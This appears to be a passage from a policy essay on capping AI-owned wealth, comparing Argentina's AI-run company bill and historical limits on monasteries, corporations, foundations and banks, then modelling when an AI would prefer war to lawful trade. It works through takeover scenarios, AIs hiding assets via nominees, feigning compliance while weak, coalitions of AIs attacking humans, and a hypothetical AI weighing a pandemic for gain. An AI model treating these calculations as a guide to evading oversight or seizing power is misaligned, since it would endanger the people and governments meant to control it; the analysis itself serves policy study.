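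An AI might sometimes need a nominee only briefly. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* points out that a model statute allows a limited liability company to continue for 90 days after its last member leaves. The paper also discusses veil-piercing, which lets a court hold owners responsible for a company they have misused, and successor liability, which can make a new company liable for debts it was set up to escape. Both doctrines usually apply after harm has occurred, but a wealth limit has to work before then.

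People could also hide behind AI systems. *From Slaves to Synths?* warns that legal personhood for AI could let people use "synthetic fronts" to avoid responsibility. A billionaire might move a fortune into an AI's name if AI systems paid lower taxes than people, while an AI would have a reason to put its assets in the names of human nominees if AI systems paid higher taxes. Taxing both on the same schedule would remove both incentives, at least if officials added up each owner's holdings.

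### Argentina's proposal and competition between countries

In May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's 1972 general corporations law. The bill would create a "non-human corporation" that is run by AI agents or robots and could hold assets and sign contracts. Human shareholders would be optional. Milei wrote that Argentina was "open for business", according to Futurism, and his government promises to leave AI unregulated and keep corporate taxes low.

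These companies would still need people, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The most autonomous type would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature, a human founder with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply. These people would give victims someone to sue, but they would not limit how much the company could own.

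The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody would be clearly accountable for such a company's decisions. He compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, which burned the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and ruled the region as a private empire. Milei replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026) that the Dutch state had given that company its army and its right to make treaties. An ordinary company has neither, he said, and a court can seize its assets or dissolve it. He added that a victim is better off with a company to sue than with no protection.

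That is a reasonable answer about compensation, but Milei's reply on concentration is less convincing. He expects AI to make it easier to start a business, so firms will become smaller and more numerous, and legal personality may turn out to be an "antidote" to concentrated power. But one owner can control many firms. A thousand small companies run by copies of one AI would look like healthy competition in the statistics, yet they could still use their combined wealth as a single owner would.

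Argentina's plan was still a bill on September 27, when experts told the news agency EFE that it would turn the country into a laboratory of artificial impunity (ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026). But it would offer AI businesses more certainty than they have in some other places. For example, a US ruling held that a blockchain-based organization could count as a general partnership, which left its members without limited liability (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*).

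A single permissive country could weaken limits elsewhere because countries usually recognize each other's companies. An AI that could not legally form a company in Ohio might form one in Buenos Aires and use it to buy shares in New York. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, who has argued for banning companies run by algorithms, feared that they would move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Delaware's supporters cite the same danger as a reason to admit AI-run companies at home.

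The possibility that AIs will move abroad also limits how much a government can tax them. Suppose an AI could move its business to a country with no wealth tax at a one-time cost of 10% of its fortune. A 12.5% annual wealth tax at home would make the move worthwhile within a year.

Arbel and colleagues think governments could respond by controlling access to things that AI businesses cannot easily do without, such as American customers and computing power. A country could apply its cap to the worldwide assets of every company that does business there, wherever the company was formed. If a foreign registry would not disclose who controlled a company, officials could presume that an AI did and refuse the company a license until it proved otherwise. This would burden foreign firms that have innocent reasons for privacy.

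Such rules would work best in a large market. An AI might give up customers in Uruguay to avoid a cap, but it would lose far more business by leaving the United States or the European Union. Arbel and colleagues also suggest that countries could recognize each other's A-corps if they met minimum standards, as banking regulators have done with capital rules. They expect agreement to be slow and hope that, in the meantime, rules in the largest economies would give other countries a reason to follow.

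Excluding a permissive country's AI companies from foreign markets would not contain them forever. Suppose the country began with 0.6% of the world economy, roughly Argentina's share. If AI systems made its economy grow by 50% a year while the rest of the world grew by 5%, its economy would be as large as all others combined in about 14 years. Growth that fast would require enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few countries can make. Those countries could refuse to sell chips to buyers that did not disclose their owners and accept the aggregation rule. A permissive country that made its own chips would be much harder to contain.

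## How similar limits on churches, companies and foundations fared

For more than seven centuries, governments have placed limits on owners that never die, such as monasteries, companies and charitable foundations. These owners have no heirs to divide or spend their fortunes, so they can keep their property for as long as they exist. No government has yet had to limit the wealth of an AI that owns property, so these older limits are the closest evidence of how well such a limit would hold up.

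### Mortmain

In medieval England, a lord collected a payment when a tenant's heir took over the land, kept the profits while the heir was a child, and got the land back if the tenant died without heirs or committed a felony. A monastery never died or had heirs, so once it acquired land, the lord lost this income for good. Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, or "dead hand".

*The Statute of 1279 and Its Antecedents* (2012) reports that landlords had worried about the church's growing influence for decades before Edward I banned transfers of land into mortmain. The drafters expected evasion, so the ban covered sales, gifts, leases and anything else done "by craft or wile" (translation from Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain*).

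They also left enforcement to the people who lost most from a breach. If a monastery acquired land illegally, its immediate lord had a year to seize and keep it. If he did nothing, the next lord up had six months, and so on up to the king. A law on AI wealth could copy this by rewarding competitors who expose hidden assets.

A second statute, *Quia Emptores*, let free tenants sell their land without their lord's consent from 1290, but repeated the ban so that the church could not use the new freedom. Parliament abolished the last mortmain laws in 1960. The official text as it stood in 1991, *Quia Emptores* (1991), still has the marginal note "Mortmain prohibited", with an editor's warning that the note is no longer accurate.

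Long before that, the crown had softened the ban by granting licenses. Jones (1975) traced the land dealings of three monasteries in eastern England in *The Crown, Three Benedictine Houses, and the Statute of Mortmain, 1279–1348*. Thorney Abbey received a license in 1314 to acquire land worth £20 a year and did not use it up until 1392. Crowland Abbey took from 1327 to 1398 to use up a license of the same size. Judged by these licenses alone, the monasteries grew very slowly.

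But Thorney also acquired land through nominees. Jones found scores of evasions, which accounted for a sizable minority of the land the abbey gained between 1279 and 1348. The crown's valuations also did not always match what the land was worth. And in 1312 the crown let religious houses count illegal acquisitions against the allowances in their licenses.

Lawyers developed the nominee arrangement into a device called the use. A nominee held legal title to the land "to the use of" a monastery, which received the profits. As the 1842 Encyclopaedia Britannica explains, the clergy then directed the courts of equity, and those courts made the nominee hand over the profits, which removed the main risk of using a nominee.

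Parliament closed the loophole in 1391, 112 years after the first statute, by requiring monasteries to get a license for land that others held for them, or sell it. Spalding Priory, the third monastery that Jones studied, used up its licenses that year, and the other two did so within seven years. The timing suggests that the monasteries were using their old licenses to legalize land they already controlled.

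The ban may have slowed the church's acquisitions a good deal, but nobody knows how much it would have acquired otherwise. Obeying the law did not protect the monasteries' property. By 1540 Henry VIII had closed all three and taken their land, including what they had bought under royal license. An AI that read this history would have reason to doubt that staying under a cap would protect its property from confiscation.

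### Early American companies

In the early United States, a business could become a corporation only if a state legislature passed a special act for it. New York changed this for manufacturers in 1811 with a general law that let them incorporate by filing a certificate. According to Hilt (2015), in *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access*, a company formed under that law could raise at most $100,000 in capital and exist for 20 years. It could have no more than nine directors, all of them stockholders and residents of the state.

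It also had to work in a listed industry. The list included textiles and glass, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law*, which argues that states used such laws to promote particular industries. The 1811 law was temporary until the legislature made it permanent in 1821.

Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), available on FindLaw, is the best-known account of how these limits disappeared. The case concerned a Florida license fee that rose with the number of stores a chain owned. The owner of 100 stores in several counties paid $3,365 a year, while 100 single-store owners together paid $500. The fee worked like a progressive tax with an aggregation rule, which counts all of an owner's holdings together. It also had the weakness of such rules, since independent stores that cooperated as a "voluntary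 chain" still paid the lower fee.

The Supreme Court struck down the part of the law that charged more to chains operating in several counties. Brandeis would have upheld it, arguing that incorporation was a privilege that a state could refuse or charge for. Montana's campaigners used a similar argument in 2026. He also listed the limits that states had once placed on companies' capital, to show that earlier lawmakers had feared large companies.

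| State | Early ceiling for some businesses | Last major ceiling | Year removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $100,000 | $5 million | 1890 |
| Massachusetts | $200,000 | $1 million, for manufacturers | 1899 |
| Pennsylvania | $500,000 | $5 million, for iron and steel | 1905 |
| Michigan | $100,000 | $50 million | 1921 |

Brandeis wrote that most companies also had fixed terms of 20, 30 or 50 years and could not own shares in other companies. He compared the fears behind these rules to the old fear of mortmain, because a company could absorb capital and exist indefinitely.

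Hilt found that limits on capital were less common than Brandeis claimed when he called them "long universal". By 1860, 27 of the 32 states and organized territories had general incorporation laws for manufacturers. Only 41% of these laws set a maximum capital, 24% limited how long a company could last, and 11% listed the permitted industries. Iowa's 1847 law had no capital limit.

A company that wanted to exceed a ceiling could also ask the legislature for a special charter. Some states granted these freely. States that still had no general law in 1860 had issued more than twice as many business charters per person up to 1840 as the others. So a ceiling was often the size above which a company needed the legislature's permission. Legislators could sell that permission, and corruption over charters was one reason states adopted general laws.

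### New Jersey and the race among the states

In 1888 New Jersey became the first state to give companies a general power to own shares in other companies, and in 1893 it removed the remaining conditions. This made the modern holding company possible. A ceiling on each company's capital does little to limit their combined size if one parent can own dozens of them. In 1892 New Jersey also made clear that a company could incorporate there and do all its business elsewhere.

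New York dropped its limit on corporate capital in 1890, after companies began leaving for New Jersey, but they kept leaving. Two years later its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modeled on New Jersey's law, because the company would otherwise have incorporated there. New York loosened its rules again later that year and revised them once more in 1901. Massachusetts rewrote its law in 1903 for similar reasons. Brandeis described this competition as a race among states toward laxer rules. By 1904 the seven largest U.S. trusts, with more than $2.5 billion in capital, were all New Jersey companies.

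States could still enforce their laws at home. In the late nineteenth century, their attorneys general usually won cases against monopolies, according to *Voting Trusts and Antitrust*, partly because a state could challenge a company's use of its charter. But owners who lost in one state could reorganize in another. In 1892 Ohio's highest court ordered the Standard Oil company in that state to leave the national Standard Oil trust. The trust's owners eventually regrouped under a New Jersey holding company, which the US Supreme Court broke up under federal law in 1911.

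New Jersey tried to abandon its permissive approach to corporate law in 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson signed seven antitrust laws known as the Seven Sisters. *Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* (2025) describes a subsequent exodus to Delaware, which had copied the permissive approach. Although New Jersey had done the most to start the competition between states, it could not end it alone. Supporters of Delaware's plan for AI-run companies now make a similar point about businesses moving offshore.

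By the early 1930s, Brandeis wrote, 200 companies directly controlled about a quarter of the nation's wealth, and a few hundred people dominated those companies. He was advocating a position, and looser charters were only one cause of this growth. Railroads and steel mills needed far more capital than the old ceilings allowed, so keeping the ceilings would have made the country poorer. Still, those ceilings are the closest precedent for a wealth cap on AI, and state after state abolished them.

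### Rules for private foundations

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and the foundation pays little tax on its investments. In return, federal law restricts what it may do with its wealth.

The Tax Reform Act of 1969 required foundations to pay out a minimum amount each year. Since 1981 the minimum has been a flat 5% of investment assets. A foundation that pays out too little owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and then 100% if it still does not pay out the rest. Foundations can count reasonable administrative costs toward the 5%, as well as gifts to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no payout deadline of their own.

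The same act limited how much of a business a foundation could own. According to the IRS, Congress wanted to stop people from keeping control of a company they had given to a foundation. The current rule, set out in the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*, generally allows a foundation to own 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever its insiders hold. Insiders include major donors, the foundation's managers and their families. If insiders hold 20%, the foundation can normally keep no more than 2%.

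The limit rises to 35% for the foundation and its insiders together if the foundation can prove that an outsider controls the company. In one ruling described in the IRS's *IRC 4943*, a foundation held 15% of a company, its insiders held 20%, and many unconnected investors held the rest. The IRS refused the higher limit because the foundation could not show that an outsider controlled the company. The presumption that copies of one AI count as a single owner would likewise put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that the copies are separate owners.

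The IRS also traces ownership through intermediate companies. If an insider owns half of a holding company that owns 80% of a business, the IRS treats the insider as owning 40% of the business. This calculation alone would not be enough for AI, because in the earlier chain of three companies, each 51% owned, it would count the AI as owning only 13% of the last company even though the AI controlled it.

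A foundation that exceeds the limit pays an initial tax of 10% of the value of the excess, up from 5% originally. If it still does not sell, it pays a tax of 200%. But Congress gave foundations that already held too much in 1969 10, 15 or 20 years for the first stage of reductions, depending on how much they owned. In the early 1980s, the IRS called the limit "one of the least applied provisions" of the foundation taxes, mainly because of these grace periods.

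A foundation that receives too much stock as a gift generally has five years to dispose of it, and the IRS can allow five more. The IRS's *IRC Section 4943(c)(7), Extension of period to dispose of certain assets* describes a foundation that got the extra time after trying hard to sell large, complex holdings in a poor real estate market. Congress has also added exceptions. According to PolicyRisk, a foundation may own all of a company if it did not buy the shares, the company's profits go to the foundation, and the donor's family does not control the business.

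In 1954 Congress barred charities from supporting or opposing political candidates, and in 1969 it added a tax on foundations that spend money on elections or lobbying. A charity that campaigns can lose its tax exemption, as a New York church did after paying for newspaper advertisements against Bill Clinton in 1992, but such cases are rare. In July 2025 the IRS told a federal court that the ban did not cover a house of worship speaking to its own congregation about candidates during services.

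The campaign ban keeps tax-subsidized money out of campaigns, but donors can still spend their own money on politics or fund a separate advocacy group, without the deduction.

### The cap on bank deposits

In 1994 Congress made it easier for American banks to operate across state lines. To prevent a few banks from absorbing the rest, it barred regulators from approving an interstate merger if the resulting bank would hold more than 10% of all US deposits. The statute, quoted in ILSR's *Market Share Cap*, counts the deposits of all a bank's affiliates together.

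The cap applies only to acquisitions, so a bank may pass 10% by attracting customers, as JPMorgan Chase did. It held $1.95 trillion in deposits in early 2023, or 11.2% of the total, according to *JP Morgan heading for highest ever share of US deposits*. It was then able to buy First Republic, a large failed bank, because the law lets regulators waive the cap in such cases. *Lawmakers ask how big is too big for US banks* (2023) reports that Bank of America had also passed 10%.

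On July 14, 2026, the House passed the Failing Bank Acquisition Fairness Act, which would narrow the waiver, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Targets Market Concentration in Emergency Bank Rescues* (2026) reported. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2026), regulators could waive the cap only if the merger were necessary to prevent serious economic harm and no sound bank below the cap had made a bid. They would have to explain each waiver to Congress within 30 days. The bill would not require a bank that grew past 10% on its own to shrink.

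The cap has probably kept the largest banks from buying their healthy rivals, but it has not prevented concentration. The three largest banks together hold more than 30% of household deposits, according to *JPMorgan and BofA Need to Make Room at Top Table* (Davies, 2026). Davies thinks fears about creating more banks that are too big to fail are largely overblown, and would welcome more mergers among smaller banks.

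Besides the national cap, the 1994 law capped one bank's share of deposits within each state at 30%, but let each state change or abolish its own cap. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), which campaigns against concentrated ownership, reports that more than 15 states abolished theirs within about a decade, often at the urging of bank lobbyists and with little public debate. The national cap survived. Both limits came from the same statute and measured the same thing, so whether they lasted probably depended on who could repeal them.

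### Why some limits lasted

| Limit | Who could loosen it | What officials measured | What an owner lost by leaving | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortmain | The crown, by license | Yearly value of land | Its land | Nominees |
| Ceilings on company capital | Each state | Authorized capital | Very little | Moving to New Jersey |
| Foundation holdings | Congress | Share of votes | Tax benefits | Grace periods and exceptions |
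| State deposit caps | Each state | Share of deposits | That state's customers | Lobbying for repeal |
| National deposit cap | Congress | Share of deposits | Federal deposit insurance | Internal growth and failed banks |

Whether a limit applied nationwide seems to have mattered most. A company could leave New York for New Jersey and still sell to New Yorkers. A foundation cannot escape the federal rules by moving to another state, and a bank with branches across the country cannot easily move abroad.

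Easy measurement helps, but it was not enough to make ceilings on company capital work. A company's authorized capital was written in its charter, so officials could check it far more easily than a medieval clerk could value a field, yet the ceilings still failed. They also applied to each company separately, which became a serious weakness once holding companies were legal. The foundation and deposit rules, by contrast, both count related owners together.

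If a government can withdraw a benefit that nobody else offers, an owner who wants to keep it has a reason to comply with the government's limits. Incorporation was such a benefit until New Jersey began selling it to everyone. Exemption from federal tax still is one for foundations, because only the federal government can grant it. For an AI, the equivalent might be legal capacity, but the threat of losing it would be weak if another country offered the same capacity and that country's companies could trade freely everywhere.

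The limits that lasted also burdened their subjects fairly lightly. A foundation can hold a fortune in diversified shares and still fund its causes, and a large bank can keep growing. The old ceilings on capital, by contrast, restricted the most profitable businesses of the age, which had the money to fight them. Congress did not ban corporate contributions to federal candidates until 1907, well after New Jersey had rewritten its laws. This is discouraging for a cap on AI wealth, because a cap tight enough to prevent dominance would be costly to AI systems and to everyone who profited from dealing with them.

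Five limits are too few to prove any of this, and they differ in age. The deposit cap is only 32 years old, whereas New York kept some ceiling on company capital for 79 years before dropping it.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

Humans ran all of these organizations, which made the limits easier to enforce. An abbot evading the limits needed nominees, clerks and witnesses, any of whom might expose him. A foundation manager who knowingly approves forbidden political spending can owe a tax personally. Company directors quarrel, retire and worry about prison. An AI could hide its assets with fewer human accomplices, and its copies might never quarrel. However, much of the pressure to loosen the old limits came from people who wanted to get rich. An AI successfully trained to obey the law might resist its limits less, although its customers and trading partners could still lobby for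 looser rules.

Speed is a bigger difference. Parliament could take 112 years to close the main loophole in mortmain because monasteries gained land slowly. A foundation's five-year grace period does little harm if its shares grow by 7% a year, since they gain only about 40% in that time. An AI that doubled its wealth every year would be 32 times as rich after five years. Lawmakers who borrowed the foundation rules would have to shorten the deadlines to weeks or months, and an AI forced to sell that quickly might get poor prices.

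The deposit cap is also a weaker model for AIs because of how fast they could grow. It restrains banks by limiting mergers, which are one of the quickest ways for a bank to grow. An AI could grow just as quickly by copying itself and reinvesting its income, and a limit on acquisitions alone would not prevent that.

Companies, like AIs, can multiply quickly. A rich owner can form a hundred in a week, but each one still needs managers and workers, who are expensive and slow to train. The need for people helped the old limits work even where the law was weak. A copied AI already has the skills of the original, so the law would have to slow growth in the way that hiring and training did for companies.

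The history is least informative about the danger that makes limits on AI necessary, which is that an AI could become strong enough to defeat a government. Apart from armed trading companies such as the Dutch East India Company, none of these owners had that strength, so none of them had to choose between trade and war. When a limit hurt them, they hid property, moved or lobbied to change the law. An AI might also prefer those methods, since they take fewer resources than fighting. If so, a tight cap would be less likely to start a war than the bargaining model implies, but more likely to fail unnoticed.

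## Whether any combination meets both conditions

The historical record cannot show whether limits on an AI could meet both the participation and dominance conditions. There is a simple argument that no limits could. An AI values lawful trade only for the resources it brings, and it can convert those resources into power. A limit tight enough to keep the AI from gaining decisive power would therefore remove most of its reason to trade.

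The earlier bargaining model shows when this argument is right. An AI prefers peace only if its lawful share of resources is at least p(1 − c), where p is its chance of winning a war and c is the share of resources that war would destroy. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is a before it owns anything, and each percentage point of resources it owns adds k points. The smallest share that keeps it peaceful is then

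s = a(1 − c) / (1 − k(1 − c)),

as long as k(1 − c) is less than 1. With a at 10%, c at 20% and k at 1, this gives the 40% of the earlier example, and by then the AI has an even chance of winning. Few legislatures would knowingly allow that.

The argument also has an unstated premise that the AI could threaten humans before it owned anything. If a is zero, so is s, and any lawful income is better than war. But a may not be zero even for an AI without rights. Salib and Goldstein note that a reasonably capable AI could gain resources by persuading people to help it, making promises or copying itself across the internet.

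### Objections to each premise

An AI might not want unlimited resources. Suppose it needs only 0.1% of the world's resources to do everything it cares about, and has a 50% chance of winning a war. Although the formula puts its floor at 40%, the AI should keep the peace if it thinks lawful trade has more than a 50% chance of securing that 0.1%. But an AI that wants to keep its 0.1% for a million years may seek power to protect it if it does not trust the law to do so.

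Humans and AI systems may also value different things. Suppose an AI cares only about advanced chips, and these make up 3% of the world's wealth. With 30% of the chips, it would own less than 1% of that wealth. If it had a 10% chance of winning a war, fighting would get it about 8% of the chips on average, so it would do far better by trading. But an AI would also need chips to train a stronger successor, so this solution works only if regulators can control what the AI does with them.

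The premise that resources convert into power is only partly true, because the law can block some conversions. In the earlier example, barring the AI from assets such as weapons and controlling stakes cut k from 1 to a quarter and lowered the AI's floor from 40% to 10%. Even perfect bans would not bring the floor below 8%, because the AI could still use the strength it had at the start.

A limit can also hold an AI's share of the economy steady while the economy grows. At 5% annual growth, a 1% share will be worth 8% of today's economy in about 43 years. But growth gives an AI a reason to keep the peace only if war would prevent that growth, so this objection weakens as human labor becomes less useful.

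The conflict between the two conditions is therefore a matter of degree, and a legislature can affect most of the quantities involved. The argument may still hold for some AIs.

### Four packages

The table applies four possible packages to three kinds of AI. All three have a 10% chance of winning a war before they own anything, and war would destroy 20% of all resources. Each percentage point of resources an AI owns adds one percentage point to its chance of winning, or a quarter of a point if the law bars AIs from owning dangerous assets.

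| Package | Is dominance blocked? | AI with a modest, fixed goal | AI that always wants more | AI that wants power itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private law rights under general law | No | Trades if it trusts the law | Trades until it can win cheaply | Trades to grow stronger |
| 1% wealth cap and political ban | Only if owners cannot split their wealth | Trades if the cap exceeds its needs | Prefers war | Waits for a chance |
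| Progressive tax, closed assets and aggregation | Probably, while returns stay moderate | Trades | Trades, by a small margin | Waits, with fewer ways to prepare |
| Renewable license with profits to humans | Only if the law also limits what AI-run companies control | Trades if it mainly wants to keep running | Prefers war | Waits, and may misuse the companies it runs |

General law does not limit wealth, so the package keeps the peace for decades and then fails completely. At the earlier rates of 20% returns and 5% growth, an AI could go from owning 0.1% of all wealth to owning half of it in about 47 years. With 80% of all wealth, it would have a 90% chance of winning a war. An AI that strong would probably win quickly, so war might destroy only 5% of resources. The AI could then expect 85.5% from war, more than the 80% it already owned.

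A 1% cap has the opposite problem because it gives the AI a reason to fight. An AI at the cap has an 11% chance of winning a war and expects 8.8% of all resources from it, almost nine times the cap. An AI that always wants more would accept the cap only if its chance of winning without any wealth were about 0.25% or less. The political ban would help preserve the cap, but it would also leave the AI less able to resist a lower one.

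The tax package comes closest to meeting both conditions. Suppose the government counts all AI systems as one owner, because they might fight together, and each year takes 20% of whatever they hold above 5% of the economy's wealth. With the same returns and growth, their share settles at 11.7%. Closed assets keep the AI systems' chance of winning a war just below 13%, so the systems expect 10.3% from war and prefer the 11.7% they hold in peace.

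That margin is very thin. If the AI systems thought their initial chance of winning was 12% instead of 10%, they would prefer war. They would also prefer war if the government raised the tax rate to 50%, because their share would then settle at 5.8%. If their returns rose far above 20%, the original tax might no longer contain their share. The package also requires humans to let AI systems own more than a tenth of the world's wealth, which many voters would find alarming.

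The license package resembles Delaware's plan, under which an AI-run company's profits would go to its human or corporate member. An AI that always wanted more would get nothing from peace and could expect 8% of everything from war. An AI that only wanted to keep running might accept the license if it thought renewal was more likely than victory.

A computing budget could make the license more attractive to the AI. If the AI cared only about chips, a budget of a little over 8% of them would be worth more to it than war, and would take up about 0.25% of all resources. Assadi identifies another drawback of sending all the profits to humans in *The case for AI property rights*. If AI systems owned their wages, companies could recover their training costs only by persuading the systems to pay, so the companies would have a commercial reason to build cooperative systems. A license that pays the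 company regardless removes this incentive.

No package satisfies an AI that wants power for its own sake, because it values wealth only as a means to power. It would obey every rule while it was weak, and regulators might be unable to tell it from an AI that was content to trade. Limits therefore have to block dominance even when every AI appears peaceful. An AI that wanted only limited influence might settle for a lawful way to be heard, such as submitting public evidence to a legislature.

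### Limits that help and limits that interfere

Closed assets let a legislature set a looser cap or tax, because they reduce what an AI's wealth can do in a war. Aggregation protects both the tax and the closed assets, since an AI could otherwise split its fortune to avoid the tax or buy a power plant in small pieces. A rule that AI systems must rent their computing power from humans would help enforce both.

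A tax or cap can also make some crimes less profitable. In a discussion of Matthew Barnett's forum post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a critic imagined an AI that could double its net worth by starting a pandemic that killed the people managing part of its contract badly. The AI has a 40% chance of being caught. If it would lose everything when caught, its expected wealth after the crime is 1.2 times its current wealth, so a risk-neutral AI would start the pandemic. A tax that took half of the gain would reduce this to 0.9 times, and the crime would no longer be profitable. A cap that the AI had already reached would remove the gain. Both limits fail if the AI can hide the extra money, and both make hiding it more rewarding.

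Other combinations weaken an AI's reason to trade in two ways at once. A heavy tax makes each future sale less valuable, and an expiry date or a risk of confiscation makes future sales less likely. An AI might tolerate either limit alone but attack if it faced both. A very low cap on an AI's property also makes fines and forfeiture less effective, because the AI has little to lose.

The hardest conflict is between restricting only AI systems and protecting them by having humans live under the same rules. Rich people would help AI systems resist confiscation if both paid the same tax. But a legislature could hardly bar all humans from owning power plants, controlling companies or funding campaigns. It would probably have to tax humans and AI systems on the same schedule but apply the asset and political bans only to AI, which would give AI systems some allies but not complete security.

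### Making humans stronger

Every package works better if the AI starts with a lower chance of winning a war. The table shows the smallest share of resources that would keep an AI peaceful if war destroyed 20% of them.

| AI's chance of winning before it owns anything | No assets closed | Dangerous assets closed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 1% | 4% | 1% |

Stronger defenses could make a 1% share enough for an AI to prefer peace when it would otherwise need 10%. Taxes and caps can't do this, because they reduce what the AI gains from peace as well as what it could use in war.

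Salib and Goldstein would therefore pair rights and duties with an effort to make humans more capable, including militarily, through better defenses and an imperfect off-switch. Their plan does not depend on a reliable global off-switch, which some critics call infeasible. Humans who were losing a conflict could also destroy resources that the AI wanted, as retreating armies have burned their own crops. Alexander and Simon add that a system for suspending AI would be at least as safe and feasible with AI rights as without them.

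A perfect off-switch would create a different problem, because humans could then confiscate everything the AI owned with almost no risk, and the AI would have little reason to believe their promises. The AI might not go to war, since it could not win, but it would have less reason to invest or to report its assets honestly. Giving courts real power over the switch would matter more as the switch became more reliable.

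The economic half of the proposal is to help people do work that AI systems want. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to communicate their needs through job offers and prices, and to invest in human skills as American companies invest in workers abroad. Brain-computer implants and other new technology might also help. These investments are unusually attractive because they would make peace more valuable to AI systems without giving them more power over humans.

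Retraining takes time. Salib and Goldstein mention the many American workers who fell behind when jobs moved to China in the early 2000s, and they accept that AI could eliminate a human advantage within years instead of decades. An AI would also stop investing in human skills once it could build a machine to do the same work for less. Defense may therefore be the more durable part of the plan, although it also has to keep pace with AI.

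Human strength also affects whether granting AIs rights is worth the risk. If war without rights is practically certain, as Salib and Goldstein think, granting rights cannot make war more likely, but it could make a later war harder for humans to win. Humans who won an early war might also learn to stop building such systems.

Suppose an AI would win an early war 10% of the time and a later one 90% of the time. Granting rights then lowers the chance of human defeat only if the later war has less than about an 11% chance of happening. If the AI had even odds in the early war, that threshold would be about 56%. This comparison leaves out the damage an early war would do even if humans won, which is another reason to avoid one. Still, it suggests that good limits matter most when humans would probably win an early war, because they then have the most to lose by letting an AI grow stronger.

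### Whether one right leads to more

Hoel and Aguirre think almost any right granted to AI would gradually lead to a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that rights exist to free their holder from control. People also sympathize with AI systems more easily than with companies, and an AI can argue for its own rights. If an AI ran a company, it could use the rights that companies have already won, including the right to spend money on elections.

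American companies began with narrow charters and later won broad rights to speak about politics, which supports part of this argument. Yet companies still cannot vote, and foreign companies have never gained all the rights of domestic ones, so a few narrow rights need not lead to full personhood. But an AI would not need to vote or marry to become dominant. It would most need the rights to own property and influence politics, which companies have been most successful at expanding.

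Hoel and Aguirre would keep AI systems under human control, register them, and require them to make decisions that people could read in court. They also favor "qualiaphobic" neural networks, designed to have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Hoel says this would make it morally consistent to deny AI systems personhood. He wants rights to stay with humans and the organizations they form, at least in the short term.

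This is the simplest way to stop an AI from lawfully becoming dominant, and it may be enough if humans can keep control. It is riskier if they cannot, because an AI that gets nothing from peace could expect to gain more from war, even with a 10% chance of winning. Designing an AI without consciousness would not solve this problem, since it could still pursue goals. Registration and readable decisions would help enforce any of the four packages.

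Barnett also expects AI rights to expand, but he welcomes this. In an August 2024 forum comment on Salib and Goldstein's paper, he said he would go further than they do and predicted that humans will probably grant AI systems rights. Legal systems have become more inclusive since the Code of Hammurabi, which gave few rights to foreigners, women or the lower classes. He also thinks that AI systems with legal titles would want the legal system to remain stable.

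In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett suggests giving AI systems many of the rights of adult humans, including ownership of themselves. He would choose these rights carefully and keep some controls on AI. He argues that if AI systems turned out to share human goals, humans would lose little by granting them property rights, because the systems could donate their income to people.

Barnett's main example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. Theft or violence could get it imprisoned or deactivated, and then it could make no more paperclips. If it could own property, it would do better to buy or manufacture them. Barnett accepts that this reasoning does not apply to an AI whose goal is theft itself, but he thinks such goals would be rare.

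The critic in the pandemic discussion replied that an AI will look for ways around any rule that keeps it from something it wants. If it is not allowed to own property, it will try to own it secretly or get the law changed. If it is allowed to own property but not to build a secret biological laboratory, it may try to evade that rule instead. The critic also thinks that most people obey rules partly because they want to fit in, and that powerful AI systems may not share this desire.

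The critic is right that property rights would not end the need for enforcement. But an AI gives up more by obeying some rules than others. A ban on all property would take away nearly everything the paperclip maker could lawfully gain, while a ban on biological weapons would leave most of it. The example is less reassuring about an AI far more capable than humans, which might no longer fear imprisonment. The dominance condition exists to prevent an AI from reaching that point.

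Barnett also disagrees with Hoel and Aguirre about what the law should protect, and no tax schedule can resolve that disagreement. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) questions the assumption that preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, he argues that AI systems with the agency and intelligence of human adults should have liberty as well as protection from harm. A reader who agrees with him may accept a weaker dominance condition.

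### Whether AI systems would restrain one another

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya relies less on limits than on a balance among many AI systems. She thinks a permanent worldwide freeze on superintelligence would be safest, but that rival countries would never maintain one. She also thinks keeping AI systems under human control would teach them to deceive people and wait for a chance to escape. She therefore prefers a contract under which AI systems would own what they need to exist, pay taxes and answer for harm.

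She gives several reasons why AIs might keep this contract. They may come to value cooperation for its own sake, and they would depend on people to maintain power grids and supply chains. They would come from different developers and countries, and would need protection from one another as well as from humans. If one tried to seize power, the others would have a reason to help humans stop it, and they could act as fast as the attacker.

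This would help most against a lone rebel, but a coalition is harder to stop. Suppose ten equally strong AI systems each own 5% of all resources and humans own the rest. Six of them consider attacking everyone else, and war would destroy 20% of the total. If they had an 80% chance of winning and split what remained equally, each could expect 10.7% of the original total, more than twice what it owns. They would prefer peace only if they thought their chance of winning was below 37.5%.

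The members might still hesitate if they feared their partners would turn on them after victory. That fear would be weaker among copies of one model that shared a goal, so competition among developers would help more than a large number of copies. Aggregation and limits on replication would also make such a balance more secure, because without them one AI could multiply until the others could no longer stop it.

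Sekatskaya accepts that her contract cannot guarantee peace. The secrecy it allows would also make the balance hard to monitor. Rivalry among AI systems could support human enforcement, but it is a poor substitute for it because the winning side might no longer need humans.

### Who would keep the limits in place

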